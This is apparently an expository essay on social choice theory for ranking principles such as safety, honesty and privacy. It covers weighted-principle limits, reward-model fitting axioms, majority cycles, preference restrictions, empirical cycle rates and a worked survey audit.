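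The table shows the counts for ten cases. They come from doubling the numbers in *A087644*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

| Principles | Reachable orderings of ten cases | Share of all orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 18,990 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 557,640 | 15.4% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43.4% |
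| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

Weighted principles can produce every ordering of n cases only if there are at least n − 1 principles. For a fixed number of principles, the share of orderings they can produce shrinks quickly as cases are added. Two principles can produce at most 9,900 orderings of 100 cases, while the total number of possible orderings has 158 digits.

A statement of principles is partly meant to exclude some rankings, since one that could justify any ranking would not constrain staff. But the excluded rankings include some that people may reasonably want. Cover points out that if one case lies inside the triangle formed by three others, no weights can rank it first or last. Suppose three requests score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0) on two principles, and a fourth scores (4, 4). Staff may see the fourth as the best compromise, but with positive weights one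 of the first two always scores higher.

A body can reach more orderings if it scores cases by how close they come to an ideal. This suits a principle like detail, since an explanation can have too much or too little. Two such principles can produce up to 916 orderings of ten cases, according to a 1977 formula by Good and Tideman given in *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021). That is about ten times as many as 90, but still a tiny share of all possible orderings.

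### A majority ordering that no weights can reach

Even if majority preferences form no cycle, it may be that no weighting of the principles reproduces the ranking they produce. Suppose a statement has three principles, and staff score four cases as follows:

| Case | Safety | Honesty | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three officials weight safety, honesty and privacy differently. The first uses 10, 2 and 1, which gives the ranking W, Z, X, Y. The second uses 2, 10 and 1, which gives X, Z, W, Y. The third uses 2, 1 and 10, which gives Y, Z, W, X. Two of the three officials rank Z above W, two rank it above X, and two rank it above Y. The majority ordering is Z, W, X, Y.

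No set of positive weights puts Z first. Z scores the sum of the three weights, and one of the other cases always scores four times the largest weight, which is greater than that sum. Each official's ranking follows from some set of weights, but no set produces the majority ordering.

Negative weights could put Z first, but then cases would lose points for being safer or more honest. The example adapts one from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024). The original has three more cases with negative scores, so even negative weights cannot put the majority winner first.

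This cannot happen with two principles if nobody uses negative weights and the number of people is odd. We can line people up by the share of their total weight they give the first principle. Any pair of cases changes order at most once along the line, so the person in the middle agrees with the majority on every pair, and that person's weights produce the majority ordering.

### Fitting weights to people's comparisons

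The body could ask people to compare cases and then calculate the weights that best fit their comparisons, instead of choosing weights by hand. Developers of AI systems do something similar when they train a *reward model*, which scores possible answers so that another model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. Ge and colleagues study reward models that compute a weighted sum of an answer's numerical features, and they call the resulting theory *linear social choice*.

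The usual method chooses the weights that make people's actual answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. If A's total exceeds B's by *x*, this model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The following example shows how the method can go wrong.

| Case | Public need | Protection of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 40 |
| D | 1 | 43 |

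Two officials care only about public need and rank the cases A, B, D, C. A third cares only about privacy and ranks them D, C, B, A. All three put D above C, since D is better on both principles. Yet the best-fitting weights for public need and privacy are in the ratio 1 to about −0.93, and the resulting ranking, A, B, C, D, puts C above D.

The officials split two to one on every pair except C and D. A score gap of about 0.69 predicts a two-to-one split, so the ideal fit would have that gap on all five disputed pairs. But A is only 10 points ahead of B on public need and 30 behind on privacy, while B is 90 points ahead of C on public need. To put A clearly above B without putting B far above C, the method gives public need a small weight and gives privacy a negative weight. C and D are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit.

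The result violates the Pareto condition because it reverses a preference everyone shares. It also violates *majority consistency*, which requires choosing weights that produce the majority ordering whenever such weights exist. Here the majority ordering is A, B, D, C, and the body could produce it by giving privacy no weight.

Ge and colleagues prove that a large class of methods, including Bradley–Terry, fails both conditions. These methods assign each comparison a penalty based on the gap between the two totals, then choose the weights that minimize the sum of the penalties. The theorem applies if, as the error grows, the penalty never falls and never starts to rise more slowly, and if giving two cases equal totals does not already incur the lowest possible penalty.

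The Pareto failure occurs because the method cannot set each case's score freely. If it could, Bradley–Terry would rank the cases by Borda count, which never reverses a unanimous preference.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the fitting process to spending a limited budget. When people disagree, large weights produce large errors for someone, so the method limits the weights and mainly fits comparisons that are frequent or involve very different cases.

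The Pareto condition can still fail when the reward formula is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters.

Changing the data gives better results. Under certain assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and every compared pair is equally far apart. Majority consistency can still fail. Real comparisons will rarely be this regular, but a developer can choose which ones to collect and how much weight to give each.

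Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, so the "honesty" voter ranks the more honest of two answers higher. Unanimity then matters in practice, because three principles will often agree on which of two answers is better, while thousands of people rarely will.

### A rule that works within the limits

Another solution is to penalise only disagreements with the majority. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores majority consistency. But they also prove that no rule based only on which case in each pair the majority prefers can always respect unanimous preferences.

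The proof uses nine cases, four principles and five people. One case beats every other by majority, but no weights on the principles can rank it first, so any rule must place some other case above it. Whichever case that is, there are rankings with the same majorities in which all five people prefer the majority winner to it. A rule that uses only the majorities gives the same result for those rankings, so it will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference.

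Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It first excludes any weights that reverse a unanimous preference. It then gives each case one point for every other case it beats by majority. Finally, it fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the case with the most points among those that some remaining weights can put there. A computer can quickly check whether such weights exist.

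In the officials' four cases, the rule would put Z first if it could, but no set of weights without negatives ranks Z first, so W comes first. Z can come second, followed by X and Y. The rule meets both conditions. It also puts a case first whenever more than half the people do, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose first place. However, if the rule gives two groups the same ordering, it may give a different one when the groups merge.

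Kemeny's rule avoids that problem if it is restricted to the reachable orderings, and it is also majority-consistent. But the restricted rule can reverse a unanimous preference, which the ordinary rule never does. In the counterexample, the majority preferences require seven comparisons between weights that form a cycle, so no weights can satisfy all seven. All six people agree on one of these comparisons, but giving it up affects only one pair of cases. Giving up any of the others contradicts five of the six people on three pairs, so the rule gives up the unanimous one.

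### Testing whether suitable weights exist

Leximax Copeland works only if some set of weights produces a ranking that agrees with every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that each person's own ranking follows from some set of weights, but real people's rankings may not.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an exact test that does not need this assumption. For each preference the weights must respect, we subtract the lower-ranked case's scores from the higher-ranked case's scores. Suitable weights exist unless we can multiply these differences by non-negative numbers, not all zero, so that the results sum to zero.

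For example, suppose three cases score 0, 1 and 2 on a single principle, and everyone ranks the middle case first. The required differences, 1 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 2 = −1, add up to zero, so any weight that puts the middle case above one of the others puts it below the other. When the number of cases is at most one more than the number of principles, suitable weights exist unless the scores line up in some special way, a result that matches Cover's count.

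If no weights are suitable, the method of Nasipuri and colleagues adds a correction to each case's total and makes the sum of the corrections as small as possible. Where majorities form cycles, it first drops enough of them to break the cycles, but keeps all unanimous preferences. The size of the corrections shows roughly how far the weights fall short. But the corrections can be positive even when suitable weights exist, because the method also requires a minimum gap between totals.

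New cases have no corrections, so a second version of the method also penalises the errors that result from using the weights without corrections.

The researchers tested it on data from the Habermas Machine experiments, in which five people ranked four AI-written statements on each topic. With 500 topics at a time, the weights from the second version reversed 1.4% of the required preferences, compared with 17.5% for Bradley–Terry. They reversed 0.4% of unanimous preferences, compared with 2.2% for Bradley–Terry.

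These figures measure how well the weights fit the rankings used to calculate them, so they do not show how well the method would predict rankings on new topics. The method also used 768 features and only had to compare statements on the same topic. A statement with five principles offers far less flexibility for fitting people's preferences.

### Restricted outputs and sampled opinions

Weighted principles can produce only certain results. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies procedures with this kind of limit in general. It considers cases with many issues, each with several outcomes to rank, and too many people to ask everyone about every issue. The procedure takes a random sample of rankings, each from one person on one issue, and must choose a result for all the issues from a limited set. A jury or a legislature works roughly like this, and so does training a language model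 on people's judgements.

Restricting the allowed results makes it easier to learn from a sample. For yes-or-no issues, Qiu uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of issues on which the allowed results include every combination of answers. If each issue is which of two cases should rank higher, weights on *d* principles have a VC dimension of at most *d*. The sample needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. A body with few principles can therefore learn from fewer answers, although the best ranking available to it may be further from what people want.

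Qiu also asks when Arrow's impossibility still holds if only some rankings are allowed as results. The answer depends on which outcomes can be swapped. Qiu calls the order "A above B" *privileged* if every allowed result that ranks B above A remains allowed after swapping only A and B. An issue is *cyclically privileged* if such orders form a cycle of at least three outcomes, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.

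The strong impossibility theorem states that if at least one issue is cyclically privileged, no procedure based on samples can meet three conditions for every population.

- **Pareto.** If everyone prefers A to B, and two allowed results differ only in the order of A and B, the procedure does not choose the one with B on top.
- **Independence.** If A and B can swap in both directions, their order depends only on how people rank those two.
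- **Convergence.** If A and B can swap in both directions and people are not evenly split between them, the procedure settles on one order as the sample grows.

The first two conditions may fail for some samples, but the chance of failure must shrink rapidly as the sample grows. There is no separate condition against dictators, because the procedure does not use people's identities.

The circle matters because privileged orders are transitive. If the orders A above B, B above C and C above A are all privileged, their reverses are too, and the three outcomes can appear in any order without affecting anything else. Arrow's problem then recurs for those three outcomes.

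Suppose a law requires the body to rank safety above honesty. That leaves three allowed orderings: "safety, honesty, privacy", "safety, privacy, honesty" and "privacy, safety, honesty". Swapping safety and privacy in the last gives another allowed ordering, but swapping them in the first gives "privacy, honesty, safety", which the law forbids. No pair can swap freely in both directions, so there is no circle and the theorem does not apply.

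The restriction removes the obstacle partly by weakening the conditions. Independence covers only pairs that can swap in both directions, and here there are none. People's majorities can still form a cycle, but the law settles one of the three comparisons in advance. Qiu proves that for every pattern of privileged orders without a circle, at least one set of allowed results with at least those privileged orders has a procedure that meets all three conditions. Whether every such set has one is an open question.

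Restrictions can also create new conflicts. If the only allowed orderings are "safety, honesty, privacy" and "privacy, honesty, safety", the body cannot put honesty first even if everyone wants it to. This is why Qiu's Pareto condition compares only allowed results that differ by a single swap. Ge and colleagues found another such conflict. Ranking cases by the number of majority comparisons they win respects every unanimous preference when orderings are unrestricted, but no rule based only on majority comparisons always does so when the ordering must come from weights.

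### Rebuilding people's choices from thirty principles

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (June 2026) tested how much of people's judgement a list of principles can capture. It used three datasets of choices between pairs of AI answers: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The researchers tried to find principles that explained the choices, then use them to predict choices they had held back.

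In the basic version, a language model generated 400 principles from samples of the choices, and software reduced these to 100 by grouping similar ones. A model then labelled each pair of answers with the one each principle favoured, or marked the principle as not applicable. The researchers built a list of 30 by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved the accuracy of a simple majority vote among those on the list. This method favours principles that are right where others are wrong over near-duplicates. A refined version discarded weak principles early and rewrote doubtful ones using examples where they had failed.

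The table shows the share of held-back choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 18 combinations of data and models. Guessing would get 50%.

| How the principles produce a decision | Basic principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote among the principles that apply | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
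| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The best method got about a third of the choices wrong. Some of these errors are probably unavoidable, since people may choose different answers from the same pair. Others come from fitting the list of principles too closely to the training data. With the basic principles, majority vote predicted 69.5% of the choices used to build the list but only 60.7% of the new ones. Refining the principles reduced this gap from 8.8 points to 5.6.

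The list also does not specify how to combine the principles. Using the same list of basic principles, the language model and the majority vote reached the same decision only 73% of the time. Refinement raised this to 78%. A language model can fill gaps in the list with its own preferences, so its slightly higher accuracy does not show that the written principles explain more.

Giving the principles an order of priority did not improve on counting them equally, though the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. A single decision tree did worst with both sets of principles, perhaps because a tree needs many branches to count votes. To reproduce a majority vote among 29 principles exactly, it would need at least 16,384 endpoints.

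The meaning of a principle also depended on the reader. When two different models agreed that a basic principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 72% of the time, compared with about 80% when the same model repeated the task. A body that uses such a list to make decisions should therefore also publish the rule for combining the principles and say which person or model applies them.

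## The assumptions under which condensing works, and how to check them

Most of the impossibility results so far assume that people may hold any rankings. Real rankings may follow a pattern, and some patterns rule out majority cycles or give the body a reason to prefer one ordering. Each pattern is an assumption about the people consulted, and the body can test most of these assumptions on the rankings it has collected.

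### Options on a line

Suppose the body asks about five rules for releasing files, running from "always release" to "never release". Someone whose favourite is the middle rule will probably like the others less the further they lie from it. The economist Duncan Black studied such *single-peaked* rankings in 1948. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives an equivalent test: nobody ranks an option below others on both sides of it.

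If everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Suppose honesty lies between safety and privacy on that line, and majorities put safety above honesty, honesty above privacy, and privacy above safety. Any two majorities share at least one person, so somebody ranks privacy above safety and safety above honesty. That person puts honesty below both its neighbours, which a single-peaked ranking does not allow. The same reasoning excludes a cycle in the other direction, and a small extension excludes longer cycles.

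The pattern also gives us a winner. If we line people up by their favourites, the middle person's favourite beats every other option, apart from possible ties when the number of people is even. Against any option to its left, for example, it has the support of the middle person and everyone to their right. Nobody gains by misreporting their favourite. If someone on the left claims a more extreme favourite, the middle doesn't change, and if they claim one to the right of the middle, the result can only move away from them.

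The full majority ordering fits the same line, but it may not match anyone's own ranking. For example, the line might run from openness through honesty and privacy to confidentiality, and three people might have the following rankings.

| Person | Ranking, most important first |
|---|---|
| 1 | openness, honesty, privacy, confidentiality |
| 2 | honesty, privacy, confidentiality, openness |
| 3 | privacy, honesty, openness, confidentiality |

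The majority ordering is honesty, privacy, openness, confidentiality.

To test a profile, the body can start with the principles that people rank last. Only the principles at the two ends of a line can be ranked last, so no line fits if people rank three or more different principles last. The original profile of 100 people fails this step, because 35 rank privacy last, 33 rank safety last and 32 rank honesty last. If a profile passes, the body places the last-ranked principles at the ends of the line, removes them from the rankings and repeats the step with the remaining principles, checking that each new placement is compatible with the earlier ones.

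Elkind and colleagues prove that, under one natural definition, every profile of rankings over up to four options is single-peaked in two dimensions, and every profile over up to 16 options is single-peaked in three. With so few options, assuming that values vary along two or three dimensions instead of one therefore excludes no profile, not even those that produce majority cycles.

### Sen's weaker condition

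Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that people need not order the principles along the same line. A profile is *value-restricted* if every set of three principles contains at least one that no one ranks first among the three, or that no one ranks second, or that no one ranks last. Single-peaked rankings meet this condition because no one ranks the principle in the middle of the line last among the three.

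Another way to meet this condition seems natural for principles. Suppose everyone sorts the four principles under the same two headings, "duties to the public" (openness and honesty) and "duties to the individual" (privacy and consent), and ranks both principles under one heading above both under the other. Any three of the principles then include two from one heading and one from the other, and nobody ranks the one on its own second among the three.

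The proof again uses overlapping majorities. If majorities rank safety over honesty, honesty over privacy and privacy over safety, any two of those majorities share at least one person. One person from each pair gives the three rankings behind the original cycle, in which every principle takes every place. The 100 people violate the condition because safety comes first for 35, second for 32 and last for 33, and honesty and privacy also appear in all three places.

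Failing the test does not prove there is a cycle. Three people with those three rankings are enough to fail it, even if the other 97 all agree. But if the body wants a list of permitted rankings that cannot produce a cycle, however many people choose each one, the list has to be value-restricted, provided the number of people is odd and at least three.

Eight principles can be ranked in 40,320 ways, but a list of rankings that excludes cycles can contain at most 224 of them. *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026) reports this limit. A single-peaked list with a fixed line contains 128. A survey of several hundred people will almost certainly include somebody whose ranking is not on such a list.

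A more useful question is therefore how many people keep the profile from being single-peaked. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) describes one measure, the smallest number of people whose removal would make the profile single-peaked. For the 100 people, that number is 32. Removing the 32 who rank honesty last leaves 68 people whose rankings fit the line safety, honesty, privacy.

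If removing *k* of *n* people makes a profile single-peaked, majorities of more than (n+k)/2 cannot form a cycle, because each would still be a majority after the removal. For 100 people, this threshold is 55 when ten are removed. When 32 are removed, it is 66, just above the smallest majority in the original cycle.

Most conflicts between aggregation rules disappear when cycles are impossible. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin consider voting rules that are strategyproof, follow unanimous preferences, treat people and options alike, satisfy independence and always reach a decision. They show that if any rule meets all these conditions on a given set of rankings, majority rule is the only one that does. When rankings are single-peaked, several published orderings can also represent people proportionally.

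### People on a line

When officials weight two principles differently, we can order the officials along a line, instead of the options. A profile is *single-crossing* if we can arrange people so that, for every pair of options, the preference changes at most once from one end of the line to the other. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, if somebody prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, everyone with a smaller income may well prefer it too.

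As with those officials, if the number of people is odd, the middle person's ranking is exactly the majority ordering, because on each pair of options, everyone on at least one side of that person agrees with them. Such a body can publish a ranking that a real person holds. If the number is even, two people are in the middle, and a majority supports exactly the preferences those two share.

The body can look for such an arrangement by placing one person at the end of a line, sorting the others by how many pairs of principles they order differently from that person, and checking that no pair switches order more than once along the line. If the check fails, it tries another person at the end. A single-crossing profile of ten principles can contain at most 46 different rankings, so this pattern is even more restrictive than single-peakedness.

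The original 100 people cannot be arranged this way, because whichever group is in the middle disagrees with both its neighbours about how to rank one pair. Only the group of 35 ranks safety above privacy, only the group of 33 ranks honesty above safety, and only the group of 32 ranks privacy above honesty.

### Opinions spread around one centre

The next assumption is about how opinions are distributed. Suppose each person has an ideal position in a space with any number of dimensions and prefers options closer to it. Without further assumptions, it can happen that whatever position the group adopts, a very large majority prefers some alternative. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, explain Joseph Greenberg's worst case. In two dimensions, three people have their ideal positions at the corners of a triangle.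 Whatever position the group adopts inside the triangle, two of them would prefer a point on the side that joins their corners. With the same construction in *d* dimensions, d/(d+1) of the people would prefer some alternative to any position the group adopts.

In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) prove that majorities of 64% cannot cycle if people's attitudes are similar enough. Their theorem restricts both individual preferences and the distribution of opinion. Preferences based on distance from an ideal position meet the first restriction. The second requires the density of ideal positions to be concave over a region without holes or dents. This means that between any two points in the region, the density never falls below the straight line joining its values at those points. Later work relaxed the second restriction to allow densities whose logarithm is concave, such as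 that of the normal distribution.

In the proof, the people who prefer A to B are those on A's side of a flat boundary halfway between the two. For these distributions, any flat boundary leaves at least 1/e of the people, or 36.8%, on the side that contains the average position. If more than 63.2% prefer A to B, fewer than 36.8% are on B's side, so the average position must be on A's side. An imaginary person at the average position thus shares every preference that more than 63.2% of people hold. One person's preferences cannot cycle, so these majorities cannot either, and that person's ranking agrees with all of them.

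The level is lower when there are few dimensions. The table compares Greenberg's worst case with people spread evenly over a region without dents.

| Dimensions | Greenberg's worst case | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 63.2% |

Unlike the general threshold of (m−1)/m, a threshold of 64% works for any number of principles. The theorem doesn't cover majorities of 55% or 60%. It also describes a large population, so a small council can depart from it by chance.

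The body cannot observe ideal positions, but it can sometimes show that the conditions fail. If majorities above 64% form a cycle, as the original majorities of 65, 67 and 68 do, no large population with those shares meets the conditions. The absence of a cycle does not show that the conditions hold, because two separate camps with few people between them violate the second restriction even without one.

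There is some evidence that political opinion has few dimensions. Crès and Ünver cite research by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal in which two dimensions explained more than 80% of the variation in American elected officials' votes on most issues. But officials belong to parties that bundle issues together, and people who rank principles for a records office may have no such bundles to follow.

### One true ordering, read with error

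Suppose, as Condorcet did, that there is a correct ordering to discover. Suppose also that everyone judges each pair correctly with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and that errors are independent. If one ordering agrees with one more of people's judgements than another does, it is p/(1−p) times as likely to have produced them. The ordering most likely to have produced the judgements is therefore the one that agrees with the most of them, which is the ordering Kemeny's rule chooses. Peyton Young identified this justification in 1988.

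For the original 100 people, "safety, honesty, privacy" has four more agreements than the runner-up. If *p* is 60%, each extra agreement multiplies the likelihood by 1.5, so this ordering is about five times as likely as the runner-up.

The profile gives strong reasons to doubt the model. If "safety, honesty, privacy" were correct, at most about half the people should mistakenly put privacy above safety, but 65 do, which is at least three standard deviations too many. Small mistakes should also be more common than large ones, yet nobody holds either of the two rankings that differ from the supposed truth on one pair, while 65 people hold rankings that differ on two. The three separate clusters seem to reflect three different views rather than errors about a single one.

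When people differ in their values, collecting more answers makes the problem worse. If the body surveyed 1,000 people and found the same proportions, they would be just as divided as before, but the leading ordering would be ahead by 40 agreements instead of four, and under the model it would be 11 million times as likely as the runner-up.

The model suits questions whose answers can be checked later, such as which safeguards prevent the most accidents. The body could test whether the model fits by giving people relevant evidence and asking them again. The evidence should reduce errors, but differences in values may remain.

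### Comparing how strongly people care

A body could also avoid cycles by adding up how much each outcome matters to each person. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that under two conditions the body must do something similar, because its utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The first condition is that each person's choices between lotteries, and the body's, follow the axioms of expected utility. The second is that the body is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is.

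The last condition means that the body's utility can depend only on the individual utilities. For each person and for the body, the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, so the dependence has to be linear. The body therefore ranks options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, and ranking by a numerical score cannot produce a cycle.

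The body needs more than rankings to apply this. It could describe three policies, each giving priority to a different principle, and ask each person to compare getting their second choice for certain with a gamble between their favourite and their least favourite. The person then says what chance of getting the favourite would make the two options equally good. If somebody answers 90%, their second choice is worth 0.9 on a scale where the favourite is worth 1 and the least favourite 0.

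If all 100 people answered 50%, safety would total 51, honesty 50.5 and privacy 48.5. If the 33 people who put honesty first answered 90% instead, privacy would rise to 61.7 and win, even though nobody's ranking had changed.

These answers still do not show how one person's scale compares with another's. If every answer is 50% but the outcome matters 20% more to the 32 people who put privacy first, privacy wins by 54.9 to 54.2. Harsanyi's theorem does not specify what the weights should be. The body can ask about several lotteries to check whether a person's answers are consistent, but not whether two people's scales are equal. People also have a reason to exaggerate, since rating a close rival low helps their favourite.

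### How often majorities cycle

If 101 people each ranked three principles at random, majority preferences would form a cycle about 8.7% of the time. A clear winner becomes less common as the number of options grows. In simulations with 25 people and random rankings, no option beat all the others in 8.4% of cases with three options, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, apply such calculations to the data that developers use to train language models. A reward model gives each answer a score, so it can reproduce people's majority preferences only if those contain no cycle. They prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, if at least three people rank the answers. The proof assumes that each answer has a positive weight and that people fill their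 rankings from the top, choosing each next answer with a probability proportional to its weight, so some rankings can be more likely than others.

They also study an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people would prefer to a rival model's. The model mixes answers exactly when no single answer beats every other by majority. Under the same assumptions, such a winner becomes increasingly unlikely as the number of answers grows, so the model would usually keep some variety.

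The theorem covers the case where the number of options grows but the number of people doesn't, so it is less worrying for a list of ten principles than for thousands of possible answers. If the options are fixed and their weights differ, cycles become rarer as more people take part, because the majorities increasingly follow the weights.

Large elections rarely produce cycles. Researchers extracted 883 three-candidate contests from real ranked ballots and found cycles in 0.7% of them. Of 189 ranked elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022, they found one with a cycle. Across 37 earlier studies, 9.4% of 265 elections had a cycle, but researchers may be more likely to report an election that contains one. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, examined 10,354 non-political polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100,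 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. A small council should therefore take the possibility of a cycle more seriously than a body with a large survey.

Single-peaked and single-crossing preferences do not seem to explain why cycles are rare. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, built 6,000 test elections from sports results, music charts and other rankings, each with 15 options and 30 voters. Only 1.3% were single-peaked and 2.3% single-crossing, and nearly all of these came from boxing rankings that barely changed from week to week. Yet 86% had an option that beat every other by majority. They also cite an analysis of two large Irish elections in which getting a single-peaked profile would have required removing more than 95% of voters.

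One of the datasets resembles a statement of principles more closely because each "voter" is a criterion: it ranks cities by 12 indicators of quality of life. Only 37% of its test elections had an overall majority winner. Opposed criteria can disagree more systematically than people do, which matters to a body that treats each principle as a voter when ranking cases.

### What surveys of values show

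People's rankings of values may be more alike than the rankings that competing criteria produce. In 2001, the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared the average importance of ten broad values across countries. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, and checked the results with schoolteachers in 56 countries and students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of samples, the order of the values correlated with the overall order at 0.80 or higher.

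This is good evidence that countries have similar averages, but a correlation of that size is compatible with important differences. If two orderings of ten values are identical except that the first and fifth values are swapped, their rank correlation is still 0.81.

Averages can also hide a cycle completely. Suppose 13 countries each have the same mix of people as the original 100. In every country, the average positions give the order safety, honesty, privacy, so the countries all agree. But 65% of people in each country put privacy above safety, and the majorities form a cycle.

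In 2011, Ronald Fischer and Schwartz compared variation between countries with variation within them, using three surveys that together covered dozens of countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries, with conformity values the main exception. Most of the variation was between people in the same country. A body therefore cannot use similar national averages as evidence that its own stakeholders agree, so it needs their individual rankings.

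The surveys also ask about broad aims in life, such as benevolence. Two people can both rate benevolence highly and still disagree about whether to release the accident file, because one is thinking of the patient's family and the other of the patient.

### Whether discussion makes rankings more orderly

Discussion might make cycles less likely without producing agreement. People could come to place the options along the same line while still preferring different points on it.

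Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea in 2013 with data from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens receives balanced information, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. They calculated, before and after each poll, the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. The share generally rose, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about the best option did not generally increase.

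Even a modest change like this can be useful. If discussion reduced the exceptions among 100 people from 32 to 20, the majority size above which cycles are impossible would fall from 66 to 60.

Comparing opinions before and after an event cannot separate the effect of the discussion from other influences, such as reading the briefing material at home. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues addressed this in an experiment around New Haven, Connecticut, published in 2010. Half the participants discussed an airport expansion first and the sharing of tax revenue between towns second, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers measured opinions between the two sessions so they could compare people who had discussed a topic with people who had not yet done so. The discussions had a clearer effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, than on opinions about the airport,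 which was already a prominent local dispute.

Discussion may also do harm. In computer simulations that Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy published in 2021, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. A body should therefore collect rankings before and after a discussion to check whether it helped. It should expect discussion to help less with safety and privacy in general, where many people already have firm views, than with an unfamiliar question about records.

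### An audit of one profile

Suppose the body now surveys 150 members of staff and 250 residents, choosing both groups at random, and receives these rankings.

| Ranking, most important first | Staff | Residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety, honesty, privacy | 100 | 65 | 165 |
| safety, privacy, honesty | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| honesty, safety, privacy | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| honesty, privacy, safety | 20 | 130 | 150 |
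| privacy, safety, honesty | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| privacy, honesty, safety | 4 | 21 | 25 |

**Pairwise supports**

Of the 400 people, 205 (51%) rank safety above honesty, 335 (84%) rank honesty above privacy, and 205 (51%) rank privacy above safety.

**Sampling error.** With 400 people, the margin of error for a support near one half is about five percentage points. The majority for honesty over privacy exceeds one half by much more than that, but the other two exceed it by much less, so another sample could easily reverse either of them.

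The three majorities form a cycle, but two of these majorities may not exist in the population. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs both produce a tie between "safety, honesty, privacy" and "honesty, privacy, safety". If the body simply ran its chosen rule, an arbitrary tie-break would decide whether safety came first or last.

**Groups.** The supports look very different when the body calculates them separately.

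| Preference | Staff | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| safety over honesty | 75% | 37% |
| honesty over privacy | 89% | 80% |
| privacy over safety | 20% | 70% |

Neither group has a cycle. The majority ordering is "safety, honesty, privacy" among staff and "honesty, privacy, safety" among residents. Each of these majorities exceeds the sampling error for its group. The cycle appears only when the body combines the groups and gives residents between 60% and about 66% of the total weight. Below that range the combined ordering matches the staff's, and above it the residents'. Residents make up 62.5% of the sample because the body decided to survey 250 of them and 150 staff.

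Every principle comes last for somebody, so the profile is not single-peaked. But only 40 of the 400 people rank honesty last. The other 360 are single-peaked on the line safety, honesty, privacy, so majorities of more than 220 people cannot form a cycle. Those 360 are also single-crossing, and the two people in the middle both rank honesty first, safety second and privacy third. Only 20 people hold that ranking, while 165 and 150 hold the rankings on either side of it. With so few people between two large clusters, it is implausible that opinion has a single centre or that the rankings reflect one true ordering with errors.

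The body can publish "honesty above privacy" with confidence because large majorities of both groups support it. To rank safety, it has to decide how much weight to give staff and residents, which a larger sample would not settle.
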